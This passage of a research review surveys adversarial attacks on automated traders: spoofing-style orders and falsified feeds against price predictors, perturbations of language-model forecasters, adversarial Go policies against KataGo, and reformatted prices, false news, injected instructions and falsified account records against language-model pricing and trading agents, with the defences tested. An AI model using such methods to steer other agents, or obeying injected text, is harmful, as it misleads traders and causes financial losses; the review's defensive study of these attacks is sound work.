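Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this first attack could not happen in a real market, because the attacker knew the model, saw the whole minute before placing the first order, and knew what the price would do next. The researchers therefore computed a single sequence of orders from past data and replayed it in minutes that were not used to compute it. This second attack aimed for a specific wrong prediction, and they counted successes only among cases the model had previously got right.

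For Ford, a sequence of orders built using the neural network succeeded 36% of the time against that network and 40% of the time against an LSTM, a network that processes the data sequentially. The orders added about 0.8% to the shares on the order book. The LSTM had seemed the most resistant for Ford in the first test, so the attack in that test had probably failed to find its weaknesses.

The sequences also made some sense to a human. To produce a prediction of a fall, the attacker placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Since offers have higher prices than bids, extra sell orders raise the weighted average and extra buy orders lower it. The average therefore dipped and recovered, and the model apparently expected it to come back down. (The 900-share bid that raises order-book imbalance from 0.5 to 0.8 would *lower* this average, from $10.01 to about $10.007. An attacker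 has to know, or guess, which figure the victim calculates.)

These orders are induced values, and the attack amounts to automated spoofing if the trader intends to cancel them. But the experiment replayed recorded data, so other traders could not react to the new orders. It also measured wrong predictions, not profits. A trading firm might combine several predictions or ignore weak ones, and it would have good reason to do so with a predictor that is right 37% of the time when choosing among three outcomes.

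### A falsified price feed

A second attack achieved much higher success rates, but it did so by falsifying the data. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker controls the prices reaching a trading program. The attacker could intercept the feed, hack the broker that supplies it, or be that broker.

The researchers used minute-by-minute prices of large American companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Three neural networks read 25 minutes of prices and predicted whether the stock would rise or fall over the next five minutes, with about 67% accuracy. For each stock, the researchers took 120 samples from three days in early January and computed one pattern of small additions to make a network predict a rise. They added the same pattern to data from the following six weeks. The additions averaged roughly 0.02% of the price, or 3.6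 cents for a group of stocks costing around $141.

The attack made the networks predict a rise in 90–94% of cases, depending on the price of the stock. Half of the test cases were real rises, and judging by the published figures, the networks predicted a rise about half the time without the attack. The attack therefore changed 40–44% of predictions, nearly all in the direction the attacker wanted. Random changes of the same size changed 16–18% of predictions, but in both directions, so the share of predicted rises moved by no more than about two percentage points.

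A pattern made for one network worked almost as well on the other two, at 93–95% for IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues suggest this is because the same code prepared the data for all three. Traders who build on the same public software might therefore share a weakness even if they train different models. The patterns did not need to transfer between stocks, since each stock had its own.

A change of 0.02% is larger than it sounds, because the networks mostly take changes in price as input, not its level, so the fairer comparison is with how far a stock normally moves in a few minutes. The pattern was less effective in the week of 2 February 2018, when the market fell sharply and a false rise was harder to produce.

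Getting control of the feed is difficult in practice. The true prices remain public, so a trader can compare two brokers' data and discard mismatches. Nehemya and colleagues recommend this, but note that a second feed costs money and that untampered feeds also disagree because of delays and errors.

Their other two defences worked badly, even though the defender knew the exact pattern in advance. One detector missed the altered data, and another raised too many false alarms. Retraining a network on a mixture containing 40% altered data reduced the attacker's success rate from over 90% to around 70%. The baseline was 50%, so this removed roughly half of the attack's effect. But accuracy on honest data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%, so the network also lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

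### Language models that forecast numbers

Language models can forecast a series of numbers by continuing it as they would text. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked several such forecasters, including the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. They also tested TimeGPT, a large model built for forecasting. Each forecaster read 96 past values and predicted the next 48.

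The attacker could query the forecaster but not inspect it, and did not know the true future values. The attack added a small random signal to the past values and observed how the forecast changed. It used this to estimate which way to shift each value to bring the forecast closer to random noise, then made those shifts. The shifts were limited to 2% of the data's average value, a much looser limit than the 0.02% in the stock-price attack.

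The results varied a great deal. The table gives the average forecasting error for a few of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Forecaster and data | Unaltered | Random noise | Computed change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, road traffic | 0.779 | 0.864 | 1.214 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.368 | 0.413 | 0.556 |
| GPT-4, exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.199 |
| TimeGPT, electricity transformers | 0.192 | 0.193 | 0.198 |
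| Mistral, weather | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.062 |

The computed change raised GPT-4's error on traffic by 56%, while noise raised it by 11%. On exchange rates, GPT-4's error was only moderately higher with the computed change than with noise, and in the weather example it was slightly lower. The computed change generally increased the errors of two conventional neural forecasters less than those of the language models.

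This attack makes a forecast less accurate but does not let the attacker choose whether it is too high or too low, which they would usually need to do to profit. The attacker must also falsify the historical record, and a 2% error is conspicuous in data as widely published as daily exchange rates.

Liu and colleagues thought retraining such large models would be too expensive and suggested screening the data first. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) follows that approach with an add-on detector for language models that forecast energy data.

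### A Go program that loses to weak play

All of these predictors were fairly weak. A much more capable agent might be harder to mislead, and Go is a good way to test this. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. An opponent can influence a Go program only by choosing a legal move from a fixed list, so the opponent can't insert an instruction or falsify the board. The program also trains against an opponent who is trying to beat it, which should expose its weaknesses.

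In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. (This is a different Wang from the one who simulated spoofing.) KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

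The researchers trained an adversary, a program of the same general type as KataGo, by having it repeatedly play fixed copies of KataGo. It started against older, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

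The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, which exposed a far more serious weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and fails to rescue it. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

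| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 search visits per move. Extra search helps but is an impractical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

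The adversary loses to amateurs, although it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. It wins because it has learned which positions KataGo misjudges and steers the game into them, not because it plays better Go.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional given nine stones would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

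The adversary transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, whereas a person who understands the strategy can adapt it to a new opponent. An automated attack's low transfer rate can therefore understate how widely programs share a weakness.

### Retraining, and the attacks that followed

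KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against an updated network that used a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was this one, after more than twice as much of the special training. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third used a different type of neural network. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might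 teach them a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant points can affect one another directly.

Each defence lost to a newly trained attacker.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
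| The same network, another attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| The same network and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same network, another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack behind the 91% was new and did not use a ring. It got KataGo to give up two stones in a place where the rule against repeating a board position then stopped it from recapturing. Nearly all the other reliable attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the work, said this was true of the attack behind the 81% and the one on the transformer.

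To a human, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. Retraining seems to have taught KataGo to handle the particular rings it had seen, but not the general idea that a ring can be captured. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will attack it, so the mistake doesn't lead to a loss. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs judged the safety of rings more accurately than a purely convolutional one, though Tseng and colleagues describe it as still vulnerable.

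KataGo's skill did not make it robust. It was far better than any human at ordinary Go but worse than a beginner at one part of it, because its training rewarded it for beating opponents that never tested that part. A trading program that has made money for years could have a similar weakness if nobody has yet tried to exploit it.

The retrained Go program reliably beat whatever attack it had trained against, and after nine rounds one new attacker was almost useless against it at 4,096 visits. Within those rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. However, the attackers that beat the final version needed between 5% and 26% of the total computing power used to train it. A determined opponent could probably obtain that much if enough money were at stake.

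The same thing can happen outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that diagnoses errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and almost eliminated the original weak point, but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

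Attacking a trading firm would be harder than attacking a Go program in one respect. The Go attackers practised on an exact copy of their target, and losing a practice game used up only computing time. Someone attacking a private trading program would usually have to experiment in the real market, lose money on failed attempts and perhaps attract a regulator's attention. JPMorgan experimented in much this way on California's dispatch software, but it got a daily report of how the software had responded. A firm that keeps its model private and changes it often gives an attacker much less information, although the transfer results for stock predictors show that secrecy is not enough if many firms build their models in the same way.

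### Go programs in 2026

*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. He did not use the ring attack. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, which he protected in the second game by reducing the open space early and calculating the ending precisely. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns. The match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength under those limits, but provides little evidence about its resistance to computed attacks.

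A month later Ke Jie, a Chinese player who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, claimed on a livestream that people can now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", even when giving the program a nine-stone handicap. He described luring the program with messy, seemingly foolish moves until it collapses (凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026)). Wang and colleagues' Go expert had won with the same handicap years earlier, but a livestream remark is weak evidence about the newest networks.

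Those networks have since changed. According to its training log, KataGo first officially released transformer support on 29 July 2026, and its practice games began switching to the new networks in late August. The log's description of them as stronger and more efficient refers to ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than these networks and had no special training on rings, so its 78% loss rate may not apply to them. That rate is still a good reason not to expect the new design to fix the problem by itself.

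## Language-model agents that set prices and trade shares

A language model reads a price as text, whereas Timber Hill's robot read it as a number. "1.47", "$1.47" and "147 cents" are three different inputs to the model, so its output can depend on the format and order of the figures as well as their value. The typed fields in Jacob and colleagues' design also end up as text in the privileged model's prompt, but the designer's software writes that text, so an attacker can't choose its format.

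Most of these agents read sentences, such as news headlines, as well as numbers. Experiments on them therefore often mix verbal and numeric attacks, and only the numeric attacks provide direct evidence about numeric channels.

### Two sellers in a simulated market

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested whether the presentation of market data affects agents that set prices. Two firms (three in some runs) sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round, each firm's agent sees the prices from the last five rounds and its own profits, then names a price. The agents also receive the formula for demand. With two firms charging *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm's share of customers is

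$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents people who buy nothing. When both firms charge about $1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about $1.92.

One of the firms is the attacker and can edit the market information that the other firm's agent reads. Lee and Park suggest that a company that formats price data or supplies commentary could provide this access, but they don't claim that anyone is doing it. The edits contain no instructions and leave the market unchanged. One type reformats the rival's price, another reorders the firms, and the third adds a sentence of commentary.

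Lee and Park measured the firms' average profit over the last 50 of 300 rounds, on a scale where 0 is the profit at a price of $1.47 and 1 is the profit at a price of $1.92. On this scale, about −1.95 means no profit, and about −4.1 means both firms charge 50 cents, the lowest price the simulation allowed. The table shows the results with two firms, most of them averaged over five runs.

| Model | No edit | Number format | Order of firms | "Weakening demand" sentence |
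|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.75 | −1.26 | −1.51 | −2.47 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.53 | −0.67 | −1.09 | −1.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.45 | −0.80 | −1.52 | −1.90 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | −1.60 | −0.80 | −1.69 | −1.94 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.19 | +0.09 | −0.20 | −3.95 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | +0.05 | −0.23 | −0.17 | −1.83 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.08 | −1.44 | −1.39 | −3.78 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.15 | +0.19 | −0.09 | −3.84 |
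| Gemma-2 27B | −1.85 | −1.72 | −0.37 | −1.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −0.24 | +0.07 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | +0.68 | −0.06 | −1.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.41 |

For the first nine models, the format and order columns average the results of several edits. For the last three, the format column covers only writing prices in words, and the order column covers only listing firms from cheapest to most expensive.

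Many of the agents priced badly even without an attack. Qwen-2.5 7B, for example, made almost no profit. This makes an edit's effect harder to interpret, because some edits meant as attacks moved an agent closer to sensible pricing.

### Changes to format and order

The format edits raised average profit for seven models and lowered it for five, sometimes by very little. For Qwen-2.5 7B, putting a dollar sign before the rival's price raised the score from −1.75 to −1.14, and writing the price in words ("one dollars and forty-seven cents") raised it to −0.42. Showing the price in cents made no clear difference.

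Some of these edits change the content as well as the format. Rounding $1.47 to 1.5 removes information, and another edit adds the market average in brackets. A price written in words was the most effective format for Qwen-2.5 7B, but a numeric field would reject it.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. One of the order edits puts the agent's own price first, which changes nothing in a two-firm market because that is already the default order. Yet Qwen-2.5 7B scored −1.45 under this edit, compared with −1.75 in the unedited runs. By a standard test, a difference this large would occur 2.8% of the time if only chance were at work, but Lee and Park ran many such comparisons without adjusting for their number.

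The result for Llama-3.1 8B is even less reliable. Its apparent average gain of 1.28 from format changes is one of the largest in the table, but the unedited model's score differed by more than that between two sets of runs. It scored −1.19 originally and +0.79 in a later set of control runs with the same number of rounds and random seeds.

The Gemma-2 27B results are better evidence that order can matter. The model's unedited score barely varied between runs, and changing the order raised it from −1.85 to −0.37. So presentation alone can change what some agents do, but an attacker would have to test the target model to learn which edit changes its behavior and in which direction.

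### Added commentary

The sentence "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand" lowered the scores of all twelve models, but only slightly for Gemma-2 27B and Qwen-2.5 72B, which were already earning little. GPT-4o's firms went from healthy profits to almost none. Gemma-2 9B's result is equivalent to both firms charging about 57 cents for a product that costs a dollar to make. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

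The effect came mostly from the sentence's content. Lee and Park tested three neutral sentences in the same place on three of the models, and no neutral sentence produced a statistically significant change on its own. Demand in the simulation had not weakened, and the agents already had the demand formula. The original sentence was therefore more false news than a change in presentation, and a numeric channel would have blocked it.

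A designer could accidentally allow the same claim again by giving the form a field for demand with the choices "weak", "steady" and "strong". An attacker who controls the source of that field could then send the agent a false report of "weak" demand in a permitted format. None of these experiments tested such a field, but it seems likely to have some effect.

It is also unclear what the attacking firm gains. The other firm's agent saw no edited text but followed the price cuts. In the two-firm markets, its price moved 83–99% as much as the target's, so both firms lost money and their customers benefited. To profit, a firm would need an edit that makes its rival raise prices, or enough cash to outlast the rival.

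### Standardising inputs and bounding outputs

Lee and Park tested two defences. The first, input canonicalization, uses software to clean the market data before the agent reads it. The software deletes lines labelled "Market signal:", removes dollar signs and certain notes in brackets, and converts whole numbers of cents to dollars.

This worked well against the commentary. Gemma-2 9B's score rose from −3.84 to +0.36, and GPT-4o's from −1.88 to +0.08. GPT-4o was still 0.53 below its unattacked score, just over the 0.5 drop that Lee and Park count as a successful attack. But with the sentence gone, the agent read almost the same text as in the unattacked runs, so much of the gap is probably chance.

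The software does not convert prices written in words, fix the number of decimal places or put the firms in a standard order, and it had mixed results against format edits. It also recognises commentary by its label, so the same sentence without the label would get through. A stricter version would accept only a number for each price and write all the text itself, which amounts to the restriction that Jacob and colleagues propose. That would remove every presentation attack in this experiment, but the agent would also miss true commentary about a fall in demand.

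The second defence, decision boundary anchoring, limits the prices the agent can set. The agent's instructions require it to charge at least its cost, to keep its price between $1.00 and $2.50, and to change that price by no more than 15% per round. Software then corrects any price that breaks these rules.

Lee and Park report this defence for four small models, which scored between −1.70 and −1.89 under the "weakening demand" sentence. The limits stopped the target from selling below cost, but the firms still made very little profit, as expected, since the limits allow a price of $1.00. An agent that starts at $1.47 and cuts its price as fast as the 15% rule allows charges $1.25, then $1.06, then $1.00, so the rule delays the fall by only a few of the 300 rounds.

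The defence hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score under the sentence fell from −0.41 without the limits to −1.09 with them. The limits also changed how agents priced under the format edits, raising Qwen-2.5 7B's score from −1.43 to +0.91. That is more profitable than the unattacked agent, so the defence did not simply restore normal behaviour.

Output limits are useful when the designer can specify the worst acceptable action. Here that action was charging the minimum price of $1.00, and an agent that does so every round makes no profit. A higher minimum, such as $1.30, would have protected more profit but also stopped the agent from responding to a real price war.

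### False news and a fake indicator panel

Trading agents read both market data and news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini and gave it 15 American stocks to trade. It received prices, standard technical indicators and a block of news text, and chose to buy, sell or hold. The attacker could only publish text that the agent would read. An attack succeeded if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares.

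Injected instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore its rules, succeeded 14% of the time. Leaving out one of the four kinds of instruction, which tried to misuse tools the agent did not have, raises this to 16%. Fabricated information, which the researchers call information injection, succeeded 62% of the time. It works because the agent's job is to act on news, so a false report that the chief executive has been arrested gives it a reason to sell while still pursuing its goal.

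Most of these attacks depended on words. The report of the arrest changed the decision for all 15 stocks in every trial. In a follow-up test on one stock, removing either the named source or the urgent wording ("BREAKING") cut the report's success rate from 100% to zero.

The attack that comes closest to a numeric one was a fake panel of technical indicators, with entries such as "RSI=18". The RSI, or relative strength index, measures how much of a stock's recent movement was upward:

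$$\text{RSI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average rise}}{\text{average rise} + \text{average fall}}$$

Traders often take a very low value as a sign that a stock has fallen too far and will recover. The fake panel changed the decision 91% of the time when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the panel made the stock look like a good purchase, and an agent already planning to buy had little reason to change its decision.

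The agent also had the real indicators, which contradicted the fake ones. In a smaller test of 15 trials, the fake indicators never misled GPT-4o, the larger model. They misled GPT-5 in 60% of them, so a newer model was not necessarily safer.

All of these inputs, including the panel, arrived as text in the news feed. If the agent had accepted only numbers, the injected instructions and the news of the arrest could not have reached it. The panel could have reached the agent only as a falsified value in its own RSI field. Software normally calculates that value from exchange prices, so someone who can only post on social media could not change it.

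An attacker could also try to lower the RSI by trading, but this would be very expensive. Suppose a stock's rises and falls over 14 days each add up to $14, which gives an RSI of 50. Lowering it to 18 without changing the rises would require another $50 of falls.

False news could still influence the trading agent if the designer uses a second model to turn articles into numbers. A quarantined model that rates news from −10 to 10 would probably score the arrest near −10, and the trading agent would receive a valid integer. Fake product reviews can distort a shopping agent's scores in the same way.

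Wang and Saxena also tested setups with several agents. When three analysts reported to an aggregator that passed its summary to the trader, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, it was 74%, apparently because the debate led them to agree on the false story.

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replacing a tenth of the news articles with false ones moved 19–22% of a GPT-4.1 trading system's decisions to the attacker's choice. The rate is lower partly because the study counted only changes to the action the attacker wanted. Another of the study's attacks changed 97% of decisions, but the median effect on the portfolio's final value was $0, so changed decisions do not necessarily cause losses.

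### Decisions based on prices alone

A month earlier, the same two researchers published a cleaner test of numbers in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). They gave three newer models a holding of 300 shares and a recent price change between −6% and +6%. Half of the cases also included a headline about a regulator's investigation. The headline led GPT-5.6 Luna to sell in 77% of cases and the other two models to sell every time.

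Without the headline, the models differed:

- GPT-5.6 Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the holding was already losing money.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall if it had only just bought the shares, and sometimes sold if they were losing money.

A numeric channel would therefore have protected Luna in this test, but an attacker could still make DeepSeek's model sell by pushing down the price. The lower price would be an induced value, as in the Norwegian case. Pushing a large stock down by 6% in five minutes would normally cost the attacker far more than a few hundred shares could earn, but the attack might be worthwhile with a small stock or with thousands of agents that respond similarly.

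Wang and Saxena simulated such a population. They started with a crash the size of the one in 2010 and added 400 agents that sell when prices fall, which increased the largest price drop from 9.2% to 17.3% without any false news. Their simulated market is fairly thin, since one agent's sale of 300 shares at $100 moves the price by at least 12 cents, so the effect on a heavily traded stock would be smaller. Halting trading automatically, or enforcing loss limits with software outside the model, removed the extra fall. Limiting the agents' outputs worked better here than in the pricing experiment because the harm came from many agents selling everything at once, which a fixed rule can prevent.

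### Falsified prices and account records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents false numbers about the market or their own accounts. One agent chose which tools to use as it went along, and another followed a fixed sequence of steps. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large technology and other Nasdaq stocks at historical prices from one October, without fees.

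In the price attack, a fake data server showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, about 60% below their real prices. The agent bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the server showed prices near their real level, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it acted as though it still owned the Apple shares.

The false prices clearly steered the agent, but the server also returned invented social-media posts, which may have contributed. The agent's records also show a large profit that it could not have made in a real market. At the true prices, those 14 shares would have cost about $4,800, and the agent had $2,639 in cash. A real broker would have rejected some of the orders or filled them at prices that exposed the false data.

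The table keeps false news apart from falsified account records. In all of these tests, the stock prices were correct.

| False input | Agent | Return without attack | Return with attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| News | Chooses its tools | 11.59% | 5.26% |
| Invented past trades | Chooses its tools | 7.81% | 1.88% |
| Invented past trades | Fixed sequence | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Holding of a stock always shown as zero | Chooses its tools | 7.81% | 9.83% |
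| Holding of a stock always shown as positive | Fixed sequence | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The last two attacks falsified a single kind of number, so limiting the agent's input to numbers would not have stopped them. In the first, the agent kept buying a stock because its records showed it owned none. The attack left it with a riskier and more concentrated portfolio, and it made more money than usual only because the stock rose.

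In the second, the agent kept selling shares it no longer had. The simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares, which loses money if the price rises), so each sale added to a bet against a rising market. The account fell from $5,000 to about $1,929. A simple hand-written program that sells whenever its records show a holding would have made the same mistake, so this failure has little to do with language models. Either comparing the agent's records with the broker's or forbidding short sales would have prevented it.

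These attacks also require much more access than posting a false story. As Na and colleagues point out, the attacker has to get inside the tool servers or the software that reports the account's state. An attacker with that access to a real account might find it easier to place trades directly. The results are more useful as a warning about faulty data, which can cause the same losses without an attacker.

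### Agents with real accounts

Brokers now offer such agents to ordinary customers. The American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May, and by 29 September more than 150,000 had opened accounts for them (Robinhood, 2026). That day it announced agents inside its own app that can trade for a customer around the clock. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also introduced agents.

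*睡着觉也能炒股？*, by 卜, reports that the agents on Robinhood perform nearly 30 million actions a day. That is about 200 per account, so most are presumably requests for data rather than trades. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how much money the agents control.

The same report lists GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 among the models on offer, but the experiments above tested none of these. Lee and Park used nine open models from 2024 and, like Wang and Saxena, relied heavily on GPT-4o or its smaller version. Yan and colleagues do not name their model. The exact success rates are therefore poor predictions for Robinhood's agents.

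Models have remained vulnerable to false news through several generations. Wang and Saxena changed the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 46% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 72% when they mixed a fabricated item into the feed as an ordinary headline. When they had instead put the item at the end under a label marking it as adversarial, Sonnet's decisions changed in none of the trials. No comparable series of tests exists for changes in number format, so it is uncertain whether current models still respond to them.

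Robinhood's agents can also draw on data from 11 outside companies. Any of these companies could in principle send false or oddly formatted figures, by accident or because someone had broken into its systems. According to 卜, an agent can spend only the money in its separate account, and customers can cap the size of each trade. By default the customer must approve every trade and so has a chance to notice a false price, such as $200 for a Microsoft share, but an agent that trades while the customer is asleep does so without this check.

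## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main attacks. A dash under "Legal outcome" marks an experiment.

| Case | What the attacker supplied | Kind of input | Rule exploited | Who lost | Legal outcome | Defence tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill's robot | Small share trades | Induced | Quotes move equally after any trade | Timber Hill | Acquittals, 3–2 | Robot stopped repricing after every trade |
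| Michael Coscia | Large orders he planned to cancel | Induced | Programs read a lopsided order book as a forecast | Other trading firms | Prison, three years | Ban on spoofing |
| JPMorgan in California | Power plant bids | Induced | Software minimises bids, not payments | Electricity customers | $410 million settlement | Changes to payment rules |
| Polymarket's Bitcoin bets | Late Bitcoin trades | Induced | Bet settles on the price at one moment | Mostly retail bettors | None reported | 60-second average |
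| Mango Markets | Large purchases of its token | Induced | Loan limit follows the market price | Mango Markets | Convictions overturned | None tested |
| Simulated stock markets | Decoy orders | Induced | Traders infer value from the order book | Traders who read the book | – | Hiding or ignoring price levels |
| Price predictors, extra orders | Computed orders | Induced | Learned price patterns | Nobody (recorded data) | – | Simpler models |
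| Price predictors, hacked feed | Slightly altered prices | Falsified | Learned price patterns | Nobody (recorded data) | – | Detectors, retraining |
| KataGo | Legal Go moves | Induced | Network misjudges rings of stones | KataGo | – | Retraining, new network type |
| Language-model sellers | Reformatted or reordered prices | Changed presentation | Model reads numbers as text | Sometimes both sellers | – | Standard formats, price limits |
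| Language-model share traders | False prices and account records | Falsified | Agent trusts its data | The simulated account | – | None tested |

All five attacks on real markets relied on induced values, partly because exchanges record trades correctly and outsiders rarely control a data feed. Checking the numbers for accuracy would therefore not have stopped these attacks.

### Which actions an attacker can reach

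Suppose an agent observes *x*, which the attacker cannot influence, and *y*, which the attacker can. If *π* is the agent's response rule, its action is

$$a = \pi(x, y)$$

For a given *x*, the attacker can reach only the actions in the set

$$R(x) = \{\pi(x, y) : y \in Y\}$$

where *Y* contains the values that the attacker can bring about. A channel of *k* bits has at most 2^*k* values, so *R*(*x*) contains at most 2^*k* actions. It often contains fewer, because several values may lead to the same action. (If the agent acts partly at random, as language models often do, each value leads to a set of probabilities, and the limit applies to the number of those sets.)

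The data types that Jacob and colleagues permit do not fix *k* by themselves, because an integer can be any size. A review score from 0 to 10 carries about 3.5 bits. Several narrow fields can together give an attacker a lot of choice. The twelve data fields in the "model hypnosis" experiments had six options each, which allowed about 2.2 billion combinations, or 31 bits.

The bound limits the variety of actions but not the loss from each. Take a trading agent that reads a single bit, where 1 means buy and 0 means hold. An attacker who owns shares worth $5 each pushes their price up to $10, gets the bit set to 1, and sells to the agent. If the agent buys 100 shares, it loses $500. If it spends $1 million, it loses $500,000 from the same bit. Its worst possible loss is

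$$\max_{a \in R(x)} \text{loss}(a, x)$$

which depends on what the designer lets each action do. By contrast, an agent that reads a 64-bit number but may buy only one share can lose no more than the price of that share.

Repeated inputs weaken the bound. An agent that reads *k* bits *T* times can receive 2^(*kT*) different sequences, so ten readings of one bit allow 1,024. A Go move is a choice among at most 361 points and a pass, or about 8.5 bits, but a hundred moves carry about 850 bits. Losses can also accumulate over repeated inputs. The language-model trader whose records always showed a holding kept receiving the same false answer and lost 61% of its account.

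Earlier inputs may also change the situation in which the agent reads later ones. Five trades could raise the Norwegian robot's quotes by five steps, which no single trade could do.

A narrow channel is also easier for an attacker to learn. If *x* stays the same and the rule is deterministic, 2^*k* trials reveal every action the attacker can cause, so a one-bit channel takes two trials. Trying all 2.2 billion combinations of the twelve data fields would be impractical, but the researchers needed only 12,000 trials because they could estimate each field's effect separately.

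### When steering pays

An attacker can expect a profit if

$$\Delta p \times G > C + qF$$

Here Δ*p* is the increase in the chance that the agent takes the desired action, *G* is what that action adds to the attacker's position, and *C* is the cost of moving the number. The last term is the chance of a penalty, *q*, multiplied by its size, *F*. Without that term, the expected gain on the position only has to exceed the cost of moving the number. In the XRP bet, *G* was $77,000 and *C* was $6,200, so Δ*p* had to exceed about 8 percentage points.

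In most of the market cases, *C* comes from trades that would make no sense on their own. The Norwegians bought a few shares at rising prices, Coscia risked having his decoys filled, and JPMorgan's two Huntington Beach units lost $7.6 million at market prices. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) suggests a test for manipulation based on this feature. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as gas. The test is whether a trader's purchases of the gas itself would have been profitable if the trader had held no derivatives.

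The million-dollar XRP purchase fails this test. So do the Norwegians' ten-share purchases, if we extend it to a large block of shares held by the same trader. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted the traders anyway, so the test describes the economics of these cases better than it describes the law. Zhang notes that the US commodity trading statute bans manipulation without defining it, and that regulators rely heavily on proof of intent, such as traders' messages.

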